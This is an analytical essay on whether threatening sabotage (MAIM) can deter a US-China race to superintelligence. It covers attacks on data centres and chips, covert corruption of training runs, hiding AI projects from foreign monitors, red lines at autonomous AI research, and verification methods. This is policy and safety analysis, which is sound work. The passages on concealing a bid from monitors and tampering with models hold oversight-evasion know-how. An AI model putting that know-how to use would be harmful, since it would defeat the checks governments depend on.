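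He also objects to arguments that assume AGI could do anything the laws of physics permit. If it could, nobody could plan a defence against it, and the only rational policy would be to destroy advanced AI work everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to get such powers first would make little sense, because no safeguards could make even one's own government trustworthy enough to hold them.

Fearon makes a stronger case that the country second to AGI would avoid conquest than that it would avoid serious losses. He accepts that AGI could help its first owner seize less vital territory, and he thinks better targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Nuclear weapons cannot protect a country's export markets or stop foreign propaganda, which he expects to produce distrust and division more than obedience. The second country also needs time to adapt its forces,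 and Fearon expects it to have some because the leader must build factories, produce weapons and train its forces before an AI's ideas have any military effect.

### Gradual progress

Mazarr reaches a similar conclusion because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly. Biology, scientific discovery and strategic decision-making involve so many interacting causes that even a very intelligent AI would not produce results in proportion to its intelligence. Where it did help, people would still have to validate its discoveries and manufacture its designs, which could take years. There would be no single moment when one side could impose its will on the other.

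In the same collection as Fearon and Mueller, Vaynman and Volpe assume that the two countries will reach major milestones at nearly the same time. They add that a country with a temporary lead would be unsure how large the lead was or how long it would last, so the country would be less tempted to take risks based on that lead.

Gradual progress may be a weaker safeguard if AI speeds up research. A thousand steps take almost three years at one a day, but about three months at ten a day. A foreign government that learned of them late might see a sudden jump, even if the researchers saw gradual progress. Uneven progress could also favour the leader in one decisive field, such as cyberattacks. Mazarr's point about validation and manufacturing is less vulnerable to these objections, since factories and clinical trials would not necessarily speed up with the research. It is a good reason to doubt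 that a short lead would bring permanent victory, though a weaker one for advantages that consist entirely of software.

### Expectations and private belief

The belief that the first to reach AGI will win can cause a war even if it is false. Mueller argues that the speed of progress towards AGI, and what AGI would actually do, matter less for deterrence than what decision-makers expect. Even if Fearon is right that no state can disarm a nuclear rival, a leader who has never heard the argument, or does not trust it, may still attack to prevent a disaster that would never have happened. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, warns that a state could feel it must strike first if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

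Mazarr agrees that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, but he trusts leaders to notice that progress is gradual. But leaders will learn about progress from advisers, intelligence agencies and companies, some of which want them to believe that a breakthrough is close. That belief is also hard to disprove in time, because a government that expects a rival to win next year may decide, after another year of ordinary progress, that the danger has only moved to the following year.

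Governments have little evidence of what a foreign leader expects. During the Cold War, each side could count the other's missile silos in photographs, but expectations can't be observed this way. A government might take over its leading laboratories or restrict its researchers' travel because it believes the first to reach AGI will win, but it might also do so to prevent theft or protect an important industry. A government may not hold a single belief, since a president, a defence ministry and scientific advisers can all expect different things. Mueller expects both countries to change leaders in the foreseeable future, probably before AGI arrives. If a briefing convinced Xi that an American laboratory was months from a decisive lead, he would have good reason to keep calling for cooperation in public while he prepared to stop the laboratory.

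## Could sabotage stop an AI project?

If the United States and China each expect the first to reach AGI to win, each will race unless sabotage would almost always succeed or would cause severe harm. How often sabotage would succeed depends on how easily an attacker can damage an AI project and how quickly the project would recover.

### Why frontier projects look exposed

Training a frontier model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the data centres holding it are too large and give off too much heat to be put underground easily, out of reach of conventional weapons. They call security at most AI laboratories "remarkably lax", and they think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and slow the project's research.

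*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) judges that American AI laboratories are far from secure enough to withstand a hostile state that made them a priority, and describes gaps in their computer and physical security. It also treats insiders as a serious danger. Many researchers at these laboratories are Chinese nationals, and the paper says Beijing recruits sources through family and financial ties to China, including those of American citizens. Beijing could therefore try to pressure many people, but this evidence does not show how many would give in.

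However, weak security makes a project easy to steal from but not necessarily easy to stop, because a spy who copies a laboratory's files leaves the laboratory working. The supporter who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article argued that stealing a model is a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states. A follower that could always copy the leader's latest model might never need to attack a data centre. But in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later review of the arguments on both sides, Delaney notes that China has less computing power and might not keep up even with the same models.

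The chip supply is a more promising target because few companies make the most advanced chips, and most of those chips are made in Taiwan. A Chinese attack there would also hurt China, since its laboratories depend on foreign chips.

### What an attack would leave behind

As Wildeford and Delaney point out, a government could rebuild its data centres or move its training elsewhere. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that covert interference with a training run might achieve even less. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice the damage before the run ended, go back to the last good copy and continue.

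Delaney suggests that interference could do more if China corrupted an American model without anyone noticing, or simply claimed to have done so. Washington might then be afraid to use the model for military planning or weapons research, which is where a decisive advantage would have to come from. A false claim would take almost no effort, but it would lose its effect if the Americans tested the model thoroughly and found nothing wrong.

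Destroying chips does more lasting damage, but the delay shrinks over time if the industry is growing fast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 100 units of computing power and plans to double its total every year. An attack destroys 90 of them. If new chips keep arriving on schedule, the country is back at 100 in about 11 months. It reaches 200 about six months later than planned and 400 three or four months late, because the missing 90 units matter less as the total grows.

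The government can also give the surviving chips to its leading project. If that project had been using 20 of the 100 units and an attack destroyed 70, it could receive all the remaining 30 and have more computing power than before. The country's other AI users would lose their computing power.

Both examples assume that the owner still has the money and the will to build. Private companies might not want to spend billions of dollars on buildings that another state had just bombed, and insurers might refuse to cover the buildings. The government would then have to pay, and it probably would if it expected the first country to reach AGI to win.

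Attacking chip factories would slow the recovery. In the first example, the country left with 10 units would stay near 10 until somebody rebuilt the factories, which could take years. But the attack would not affect chips already in use, so it would work best long before a rival was close to superintelligence, when leaders would have the least evidence to justify it.

MIRI proposes to resolve this by moving the red line back to the production of advanced chips, or to their concentration in large data centres, where governments could more easily monitor a rival and block its progress. It accepts that this would delay some of AI's other benefits. The earlier red line would also mean threatening sabotage over ordinary commercial activity, which Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to leave alone.

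Attacks on buildings would not erase what researchers had learned. A finished model is a set of files, and its owner can keep copies in many places. *Against Racing to AGI* points out that progress in algorithms and chip design does not depend on large computer clusters in particular places, and concludes that deterrence would probably slow AI without halting it permanently.

But the files can't be used for research until they run on chips. The 10,000 AI researchers that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine would need an enormous number of chips to work at 100 times human pace, so destroying most of a country's computing power could interrupt an intelligence recursion even if every copy of the model survived. Data centres would therefore probably remain worthwhile targets, at least until better algorithms allowed a recursion to run on far fewer chips.

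### How many targets?

Mazarr doubts that either country could carry out the threat without nuclear weapons, because he estimates there are "hundreds" of targets. But Delaney expects that a determined China could sabotage American AI "somewhat effectively" without nuclear weapons.

The two estimates define success differently. Mazarr considers an attack on the other country's AI infrastructure as a whole, while Delaney counts sabotage as successful if it delays American AI by at least six months. Attacking a few well-chosen sites might cause such a delay, particularly if one laboratory were far ahead of the others. But the attacker would have to know which sites matter, and the fewer it attacked, the more each mistake would reduce its chance of success. If it chose wrongly, it would have risked war and left the project running.

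Delaney describes AI computing as currently very centralised and relatively easy to sabotage or destroy. Wildeford and Delaney had earlier stressed that training increasingly does not need to happen in one place. *Against Racing to AGI* predicts that large data centres will eventually be unnecessary for advancing beyond today's frontier, but says frontier development may still need large clusters.

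Dispersing an AI project would protect it more if the sites were small. A company that splits its training between five enormous data centres gives an attacker five targets instead of one, but each is still hot, easy to spot and hard to bury. Thousands of small sites would be almost impossible to destroy from the air, but the slow connections between them would waste much of their computing power. A government would have to accept that loss in order to hide the project, and it would be a serious setback for the leader in a close race.

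The two countries also have different means of attack. American aircraft can strike targets on other continents, as they did in Iran in 2025. China is much less able to carry out a large non-nuclear attack on the American mainland, so it would depend more on spies, hackers and pressure on the chip supply. If these stopped working, the United States could still threaten Chinese data centres with conventional weapons, but China could not make a comparable threat, and deterrence would no longer be mutual.

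### Three attacks on nuclear programmes

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and the record of such efforts gives some idea of what sabotage can achieve.

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that Israel feared Iraq would use to make plutonium for a bomb. Iraq responded with a much larger secret programme to enrich uranium. Historians disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Saddam Hussein try harder to get one. Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, when it lost the Gulf War and international inspectors uncovered and dismantled the programme.

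Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged uranium-enriching centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant in about 2009 and 2010. MIRI writes that it probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected. Outside estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear programme ranged from almost nothing to about two years. Iran replaced the damaged machines, and by 2015, when it agreed to limit the programme, it had about 19,000 centrifuges.

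In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. The United States used its heaviest conventional bombs on Fordow, which lay deep inside a mountain. A preliminary American intelligence assessment, leaked within days, put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months. The Pentagon later estimated one to two years, and the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency thought Iran could start enriching uranium again within months. Less than two weeks after the American strikes, Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency, whose inspectors could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

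Iraq and Iran kept their scientists and their ambitions after their nuclear programmes were attacked, and both became harder to monitor, as Iraq moved its work into secret facilities and Iran shut inspectors out. An AI project that went underground after an attack might also be harder to find. Yet Iraq never built a bomb, and Iran had not built one by the time of the 2025 strikes, decades after its programme began. Repeated sabotage, combined with sanctions and inspections, may keep a weak state from its goal for a long time.

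The United States and China would be much harder to hold back than Iraq and Iran, which were far poorer than their attackers and had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Iraq and Iran also needed equipment that few suppliers would sell them, whereas AI companies buy chips in enormous numbers for ordinary business. But a year's delay could matter much more in AI. At the tenfold pace of research that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, a six-month interruption would mean five years of lost progress.

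### If only missiles remain

*Against Racing to AGI* argues that deterrence could become much more dangerous as security improves. If frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. One state might then fire on a data centre, at the risk of nuclear war, because it wrongly believed its rival was training its most advanced AI there. The rival's efforts to hide its work could lead to such a mistake.

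The argument depends first on whether covert methods would stop working. *Against Racing to AGI* says they are already less powerful than people assume, because few cyberattacks have had a very large effect, even in wars involving states with leading cyber forces. It also predicts that AI will help defenders, since a well-funded project could use many AIs to find and fix flaws in its own software, and better surveillance could make covert sabotage harder.

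AI systems became much better at finding and exploiting software weaknesses in 2025 and 2026, which helps both attackers and defenders. An attacker needs only one unfixed weakness and can choose when to use it, while a defender has to protect everything, including outside suppliers' software and equipment, and staff whom a foreign government could bribe or threaten.

The project that rivals most want to stop is also likely to have the best AI to defend itself. Its advantage would be greatest during an intelligence recursion, which is when Hendrycks and colleagues would want rivals to act. Mazarr similarly says that a side that reached superintelligence before being attacked could prevent the attack. So although attackers have the advantage now, when software is full of faults and laboratories are badly protected, they may lose it by the time an intelligence recursion begins.

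Deterrence can break down even if covert sabotage usually works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader values winning at 100, the follower puts its loss from the leader's victory at 100, the follower notices every attempt, and sabotage harms both sides equally. If sabotage works 80 per cent of the time, the harm must exceed 25 to deter the leader, and the follower would accept up to 80. At 70 per cent, the harm must exceed 43, and the follower would accept up to 70. At 60 per cent, the harm must exceed 67, but the follower would accept no more than 60, so no threat of sabotage could be both credible and severe enough to deter the leader.

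A missile strike might be more reliable. If it worked 90 per cent of the time, the harm would have to be between 11 and 90 for the threat to deter. Suppose nearly all of that harm came from the risk of a war that would do 1,000 in harm to each side. Both governments would then have to put the chance of war after a strike between about 1 and 9 per cent. Many governments would surely put it higher for an attack on the territory of a nuclear power. The country in the lead would then expect no strike and keep racing, and the follower would have to choose between defeat and a war it did not want.

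So *Against Racing to AGI* is right that losing covert methods would be dangerous, but a state would still have options besides missiles. It could try to block its rival's supply of chips, impose sanctions or threaten something else its rival valued. Some of these measures also carry a serious risk of war, and a blockade of Taiwan might be as dangerous as a strike on a data centre. Others, such as export controls, are already in use.

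Governments could also limit the security of their AI projects so that covert sabotage still works, as Hendrycks recommends. Delaney notes that rivals would then be less likely to escalate to missile strikes. But a government that expects the first to reach AGI to win would be the least likely to leave its project open to sabotage.

*Against Racing to AGI* adds that a standoff could become unstable even if only some states lost their covert options. Russia, which Delaney thinks cannot otherwise compete in AI, might be one of those states. If American security became good enough to keep Russian hackers out, Russia might have only missiles left, while China still had other ways to apply pressure.

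### Delaying a project and stopping it

MIRI describes tabletop exercises in which players act as governments. In these games, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both projects continued more slowly. The author had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, though he admits the sample was limited. Players also risk nothing by carrying on, whereas a real government might give up after losing several expensive data centres.

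Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down to avoid a world war. Together, these give about a 42 per cent chance that China's attacks cause such a delay, made up of a 25 per cent chance that the United States then backs down and a 17 per cent chance that it does not. These are one analyst's judgements, but they imply a considerable chance that the race would continue even after sabotage caused a serious delay.

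How much sabotage would help China would depend on the size of the American lead. If China were six months behind, delaying the American project by three months would leave the United States ahead, while delaying it by a year would put China ahead and give Washington the same reason to attack that Beijing had before. Sabotage would then have changed who was ahead without making either side safer, unless China also held back its own project.

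The threat of delay also works poorly against a government that cares mainly about reaching AGI first. A delay shorter than its lead would still let it finish first, so threatening one gives it no reason to stop. Threatening a longer delay gives it a reason to sabotage its rival too.

Sabotage might still achieve the temporary standoff that Hendrycks and Khoja want if the attacker were willing to repeat it. Each time, the attacker would have to find sites that the owner had moved or protected since the last attack, and would give the owner another occasion to retaliate.

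## Could each side see the other's progress and agree on a limit?

A government has to notice a rival's bid for superintelligence before it can sabotage it, and two governments can keep to a limit only if each can tell when the other crosses it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that a runaway acceleration of AI research may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out. A government watching its rival can therefore miss a real bid or mistake ordinary work for one.

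### What outsiders can see

Frontier data centres are hard to hide because they are large, give off a lot of heat and use a lot of electricity. Intelligence agencies can use these signs to estimate how much computing power a country has and where it is. Private researchers already do the same with satellite photographs and building permits.

The buildings where AI is developed reveal little about the research inside them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, acknowledges that public benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do) cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

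That November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave outsiders a rare look inside a laboratory. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train a model) had not caused it. A foreign agency that counted only Anthropic's chips would probably have missed the change.

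Watching Anthropic's products would not have helped much either. Between July and October the company finished training three models that it had not released when METR published its report. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar case. On 7 August OpenAI tightened security around Astra, its most capable model, after finding early evidence that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models in the training and experiments the report analysed fell by 59.2 per cent. But researchers shifted to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that total use dropped by only about 2 per cent,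 so someone monitoring the electricity supply would have seen almost no change. A country that stopped an intelligence recursion and gave the chips to other projects might look just as busy as before.

### How a watcher could go wrong

In AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold describes four ways in which this limited view could undermine deterrence. The first is that governments may watch too few signs of progress. Hendrycks and colleagues emphasise computing power, chips and data centres, but Arnold thinks new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient learning from data could matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations by releasing R1, which had cost considerably less to develop than American frontier models. A bid for AGI that relied on a similar advance could go unnoticed because it seemed to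 have too few chips. Counting chips could also cause a false alarm. Arnold imagines Washington seeing China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that it is surging ahead, when China is preparing a nationwide cloud computing service.

DeepSeek's R1 is weaker evidence than it looks that a rival could miss a bid for superintelligence, because it roughly matched a model that OpenAI had already released. With few chips, it is easier to match an existing model than to build a better one, so R1 does not show that a country could reach superintelligence that way.

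Progress could also come in bursts too quick for intelligence agencies to detect in time. If an agency reviewed a rival's laboratories every three months, a laboratory that began an intelligence recursion the day after a review would have almost three months before the next one. An agency worried about this might report weaker signs sooner, and then mistake a rush to launch an ordinary product, with cancelled holidays and extra electricity use, for a recursion.

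The number of places to watch makes monitoring harder. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, each decentralised to some degree. Chinese agents who concentrated on the three most famous could miss a bid for AGI at a fourth. They could also suspect a company of hiding a training run when it had split the run across several sites only because no single site had enough electricity. Still, Arnold thinks China has the easier task, because American laboratories have lax security and Chinese laboratories have close ties to their government, which can watch people more freely. American researchers can partly make up for this by downloading and studying China's open models, but those models don't show what their developers have kept back. If Arnold is right that China has the easier task, Washington is more likely than Beijing to be surprised by the other's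 progress.

Finally, spying can cause a crisis. An agent who can check a laboratory's progress can often steal its methods too, and a government that catches one cannot easily tell whether the agent came to check, to steal or to prepare sabotage. The government might then raise a false alarm about an imminent attack. Arnold also expects states to spread false information that understates their progress, which would help them conceal a bid for AGI.

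Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments adopted MAIM. That is true, but some strategies depend more on visibility than others, because a government needs earlier warning to prevent a rival's breakthrough than to survive it.

Better intelligence would reduce both missed bids for AGI and false alarms, but being more cautious with the same intelligence reduces false alarms only by missing more bids. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of a rival's 1,000 large AI projects are real bids, and that an agency recognises 90 per cent of the bids but mistakes 10 per cent of the ordinary projects for bids. It misses five bids and raises 140 alarms, 95 of them false. If it waits for a second, equally good source to confirm each alarm, the false alarms fall to about 10, but it misses about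 10 bids. A government that expects the first to reach AGI to win will be more afraid of missing a bid, so it will tend to accept the false alarms.

### Where to draw the line

In his critique of MAIM, published by MIRI, David Abecassis sets three conditions for a good red line. A state must be unable to do what its rival fears without crossing the line, the rival must be able to monitor the line, and the two must be able to communicate clearly about it. He thinks a line at intelligence recursion, the main one Hendrycks and colleagues propose, does not meet these conditions.

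One of his reasons is that the line comes late. By the time AIs are ready to run AI research by themselves, their owner may be very close to a decisive advantage, such as a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal, so the rival would have to notice and respond almost perfectly.

Another problem is what strategists call salami slicing, in which a state takes what it wants in steps too small to justify a response. A laboratory might at first let AIs write its code but have a researcher approve every experiment. It then lets the AIs choose the experiments, and a researcher checks the results each evening. A few months later the researcher checks once a week, and eventually only reads a summary. The laboratory has moved from assisted to almost autonomous research without changing much from one week to the next. A rival that had tolerated the daily checks would find it hard to justify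 attacking over the weekly ones. Abecassis expects the help that AI gives researchers to increase smoothly in much this way.

Governments could draw the line earlier, at the abilities that would make a recursion possible. Abecassis thinks this has problems too, because training a model to be better at programming will probably also make it better at AI research, so a ban on one would restrict the other. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. They can also improve it later, with further training or with software that lets it work on longer tasks. A model could therefore pass inspection and cross the line months later.

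Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is a specific enough threshold to be useful. If a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation with no human direction, they write, "disruption would clearly be warranted". They agree that a vague threshold such as "AGI" would not work, but say deterrence doesn't need precision. The United States has not said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and no rival has shut down the American power grid to find out. Hendrycks and Khoja also point out that laws often use deliberately loose terms such as "reasonable" and still influence how people behave.

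The cyberattack example shows that a state can leave unclear how much harm it will tolerate. But everyone would know if the power went out across half of America, whereas a recursion could begin without any outside sign. Like the American threat, a threat about recursion would be vague about the response, but it would also be vague about whether recursion had begun. Courts can apply loose terms because they can demand documents and question witnesses, and a foreign government has no such power over a laboratory.

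Ambiguity about a limit also works best on a government that is content to stay well below it. A government that expects the first to reach AGI to win has a strong incentive to go as far as it thinks it can without being attacked, and will treat uncertainty about the limit as room to advance.

The dispute is also about whether governments would have time to respond. Abecassis finds it plausible that a recursion could move too fast for any response. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from the start of a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which they consider plenty. They would probably be right if it took two years, but four months might be too short. METR needed about 11 weeks to assess one laboratory, even with the company's cooperation, a large amount of internal data and interviews with employees. A foreign agency would have none of that help, and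 its government would then have to decide what to do. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if recursion proves too late a trigger, governments could use inspections to enforce earlier lines. This is reasonable, but it makes inspections necessary rather than merely helpful.

### Testing the line on the laboratories of 2026

By September 2026, two American companies were reporting how much of their AI research was done by AI. Their reports give some idea of how a limit set at "fully autonomous" research would work in practice.

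Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*. At AL0, AI plays no part in a task. At AL3 it does large chunks of the work under close human direction, at AL4 it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and at AL5 it works with no person involved. Anthropic put 26 per cent of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It put more than 90 per cent at AL3 or above and none at AL5. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for measuring this and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

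OpenAI used a different measure. It announced on 6 September that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from AI agents for every day of human work, whereas before June the agents had worked less in total than the people. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning was still a tiny share of the agents' output, and OpenAI's researchers still set the priorities.

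By both companies' accounts, nobody had crossed the line that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. But the accounts also show why it might be easy to approach. Anthropic's figure went from almost nothing to a quarter in six months without any event that an outsider could have pointed to. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher working "under human supervision" by March 2028. If the supervision were light enough, OpenAI could gain most of the speed of a recursion and still truthfully say that its research was not fully autonomous.

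A laboratory can also pull far ahead without reaching the line. The Indian Express quotes METR's finding that Anthropic had made "roughly two years of historical progress over the last year" while people remained in control. A rival that had continued at the old pace and copied nothing would have fallen another year behind. Reviewing an earlier Anthropic report in May, METR (2026) had objected that the company's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

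Anthropic had also set an early-warning threshold for itself, and it had all the data and invited outsiders to check. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It also said that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. If a company and the reviewers it invited can disagree about whether its models crossed its own threshold, two hostile governments would find it much harder to agree.

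A foreign intelligence service almost certainly could not tell from satellite images and electricity use whether AI was assisting a laboratory's researchers or doing the research on its own. Someone inside the laboratory could do better, since thousands of employees would notice if their ideas were no longer needed. But even good inside information can mislead. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while benchmark scores suggested that the models were improving less than twice as fast as before. A spy who obtained only the staff survey might report that recursive self-improvement had begun, and one who obtained only the scores might report fast but normal progress. METR found that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers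 were also very uncertain.

The difference may become clearer as automation goes further. A company that put nearly all its computing power into AI-run research might have to serve fewer customers, and its spending would change. These signs would be useful, but a government would see them only after the recursion had started.

### Ways of checking

Spying alone would leave too much unclear, so a workable limit would probably require the two governments to let each other check compliance. Hendrycks and Khoja say that recent work on verification has given "an early yet promising picture" of how to do this. In 2026 some methods were much closer to use than others.

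Locating chips is probably the most advanced method of verification. A server in a known place sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be within about 1,500 kilometres of the server. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, said in December 2025 that it had built software to locate its chips, though customers can choose whether to install it. A government could use this method to learn roughly where a chip is, but not what it is doing. The method also depends on the owner's trust. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspicions that chips sold in China contained tracking features or hidden controls, which Nvidia denied. Washington would have similar doubts about location software in Chinese chips.

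Declaring sites needs less new technology. Under New START, the United States and Russia gave each other lists of their missile bases and let inspectors visit some of them. The United States and China could list every data centre above a certain size and check each other's lists against satellite images and electricity records. Chips that a country already had when the lists began would be harder to account for. If a country had two million advanced chips and could account for 95 per cent of them, the missing 100,000 would be about as many as one of the largest data centres held in 2024. Barnett and Scher therefore want governments to start tracking all AI chips soon, which they think would make a secret data centre much less likely. They also suggest an international ban on putting data centres in submarines or bunkers. Governments could already do much of this if they agreed to it.

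Neither method would show whether AIs were running their own research. To check that, inspectors would need to know what the chips were computing, without learning the owner's secrets. In one possible design, the chips record a digital fingerprint of every program they run, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. Inspectors choose some records at random, and the owner reruns those programs on a sealed computer that both sides trust. The computer reports only whether the fingerprints match and whether the programs followed the agreed rules. Engineers have tested parts of such systems, but no rival governments have used a complete one on each other's AI projects.

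Nuclear history suggests that a working device may not be enough. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed equipment that could confirm that a container held weapons plutonium without revealing the weapon's design. The prototypes worked, but the governments never used them. Verifying whether AI research is autonomous would also be harder. A machine can measure how much plutonium is in a box, but whether research is autonomous depends on what the people involved actually do. Inspectors might confirm that a researcher had approved each step without being able to tell whether the researcher had read it.

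Anthropic's openness with METR shows how difficult the secrecy problem is even between friendly organisations. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what was driving the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". A Chinese inspector would need this information to judge whether a recursion was under way, and China could use it to catch up. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations regular access comparable to that of its own risk teams. This could eventually provide good evidence for the American public, but Beijing would have little reason to trust American evaluators working inside an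 American company.

### Getting a rival to open up

Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to persuade governments to accept inspections. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state needs a red line it can monitor before it can make the threat, and monitoring that line requires the inspections that the threat is supposed to produce. He thinks a state could avoid this problem only by threatening other things its rival values, which he regards as close to blackmail.

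A less drastic approach may offer a partial solution. Governments can see large data centres by satellite, so one could tie its threat to the other's refusal to declare or open a site that the images clearly show. Such pressure can work. Iraq readmitted weapons inspectors in November 2002 because it feared an American attack. But the inspectors found no banned weapons programmes, and the United States still invaded four months later. A government that opens its laboratories under threat needs to believe that a clean result will protect it. China, unlike Iraq, could also threaten the United States in return.

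A government that expects the first to reach AGI to win will also see partial openness differently from one that expects a long contest. A country that wants only to sell more AI has a reason to show its laboratories to worried foreigners, since it loses little beyond trade secrets and may avoid being attacked, but a country making a bid would be showing its rival which sites to attack. Hiding even part of the project could help it a great deal, since in the earlier model halving the chance that a bid is detected raises the harm needed to deter it from 39 to 178. The more of the buildings a rival can see, the more a country making a bid gains by hiding the research inside them, for example by keeping its best models unreleased or giving its most important project a routine name.

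Every laboratory has a commercial reason for secrecy, as Anthropic's redactions show. For now, a state could refuse openness on the same grounds even if it had nothing to hide, so its rival would learn less from the refusal than Hendrycks and Khoja expect. A refusal would be more informative if governments first agreed on what companies must disclose.

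## Does mutual vulnerability prevent attacks or provoke them?

A government that opens its laboratories to calm a rival also shows the rival where to strike. Supporters of MAIM expect this exposure to keep the peace. Critics think that if both projects are exposed and both governments have attacks prepared, the threat of sabotage may provoke the attacks it was meant to make unnecessary.

### Fighting now instead of later

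States sometimes start wars because they expect to be weaker in a few years. In the summer of 1914, German generals believed that Russia would finish rearming by about 1917 and that Germany could not win a war after that, so several of them wanted war immediately. Britain, by contrast, let the United States overtake it in industry around 1900, partly because it did not expect an American attack. A declining state has a reason to attack only if it also believes that its rival will use its new strength, that fighting now would prevent the change, and that no promise the rival makes today will bind it later.

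Most of these reasons come from the belief that the first to reach AGI wins. A state that believes this expects its decline to be sudden and permanent, and a winner that nobody can resist has no need to keep its promises.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash develop a framework of variables that shape the risk of preventive war and apply it to AGI. They find an attack most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if those leaders also expect the rival to use the advantages aggressively. A cheap and effective means of attack raises the risk further. Even so, Burdette and Demelash think preventive war is much less likely than Hendrycks and colleagues do. Burdette also wrote an essay with Mueller and other RAND colleagues, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big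 War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025). It lists a preventive attack on a rival's AI as one of the six ways, but concludes that AI probably won't cause a major war.

That conclusion is reassuring about governments in general, but less so about two that privately expect the first to reach AGI to win, since they already hold the beliefs that Burdette and Demelash consider most dangerous. In his newsletter Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes a dilemma for people who advise governments, because keeping leaders uninformed about powerful AI sounds crazy, but the more seriously leaders take it, the more likely they are to consider an attack.

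A government that expects the first to reach AGI to win also has more to lose by waiting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it sees a 30 per cent chance that its rival is making a real bid for superintelligence. Sabotage today would stop a real bid four times in five. In three months the government will know whether the bid is real, but by then the rival will have protected its project and sabotage will work only half the time. The government can attack now, or wait and attack only if the bid is real. It puts its own loss from carrying out sabotage at 30. If it puts its loss from the rival's victory at 100, an attack today is worth minus 6 compared with never attacking, and waiting is worth 6, so it waits. If it puts its loss from the rival's victory at 1,000, an attack today is worth 210 and waiting is worth 141, so it attacks despite a 70 per cent chance that the rival is not making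 a real bid.

Real leaders might be more cautious when they know so little. *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a Spanish listing of a RAND paper on preventive action, acknowledges that uncertainty could either increase the pressure to act or discourage leaders from taking great risks. Kreps considers the long, uncertain period before AGI the most dangerous, and argues that a faster and more transparent race could be safer because both sides would form similar expectations. Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed is the danger because rivals in a hurry neglect safety and security. In the example above, openness helps because the government learns the truth sooner, but speed alone makes things worse because the government has less time to learn it.

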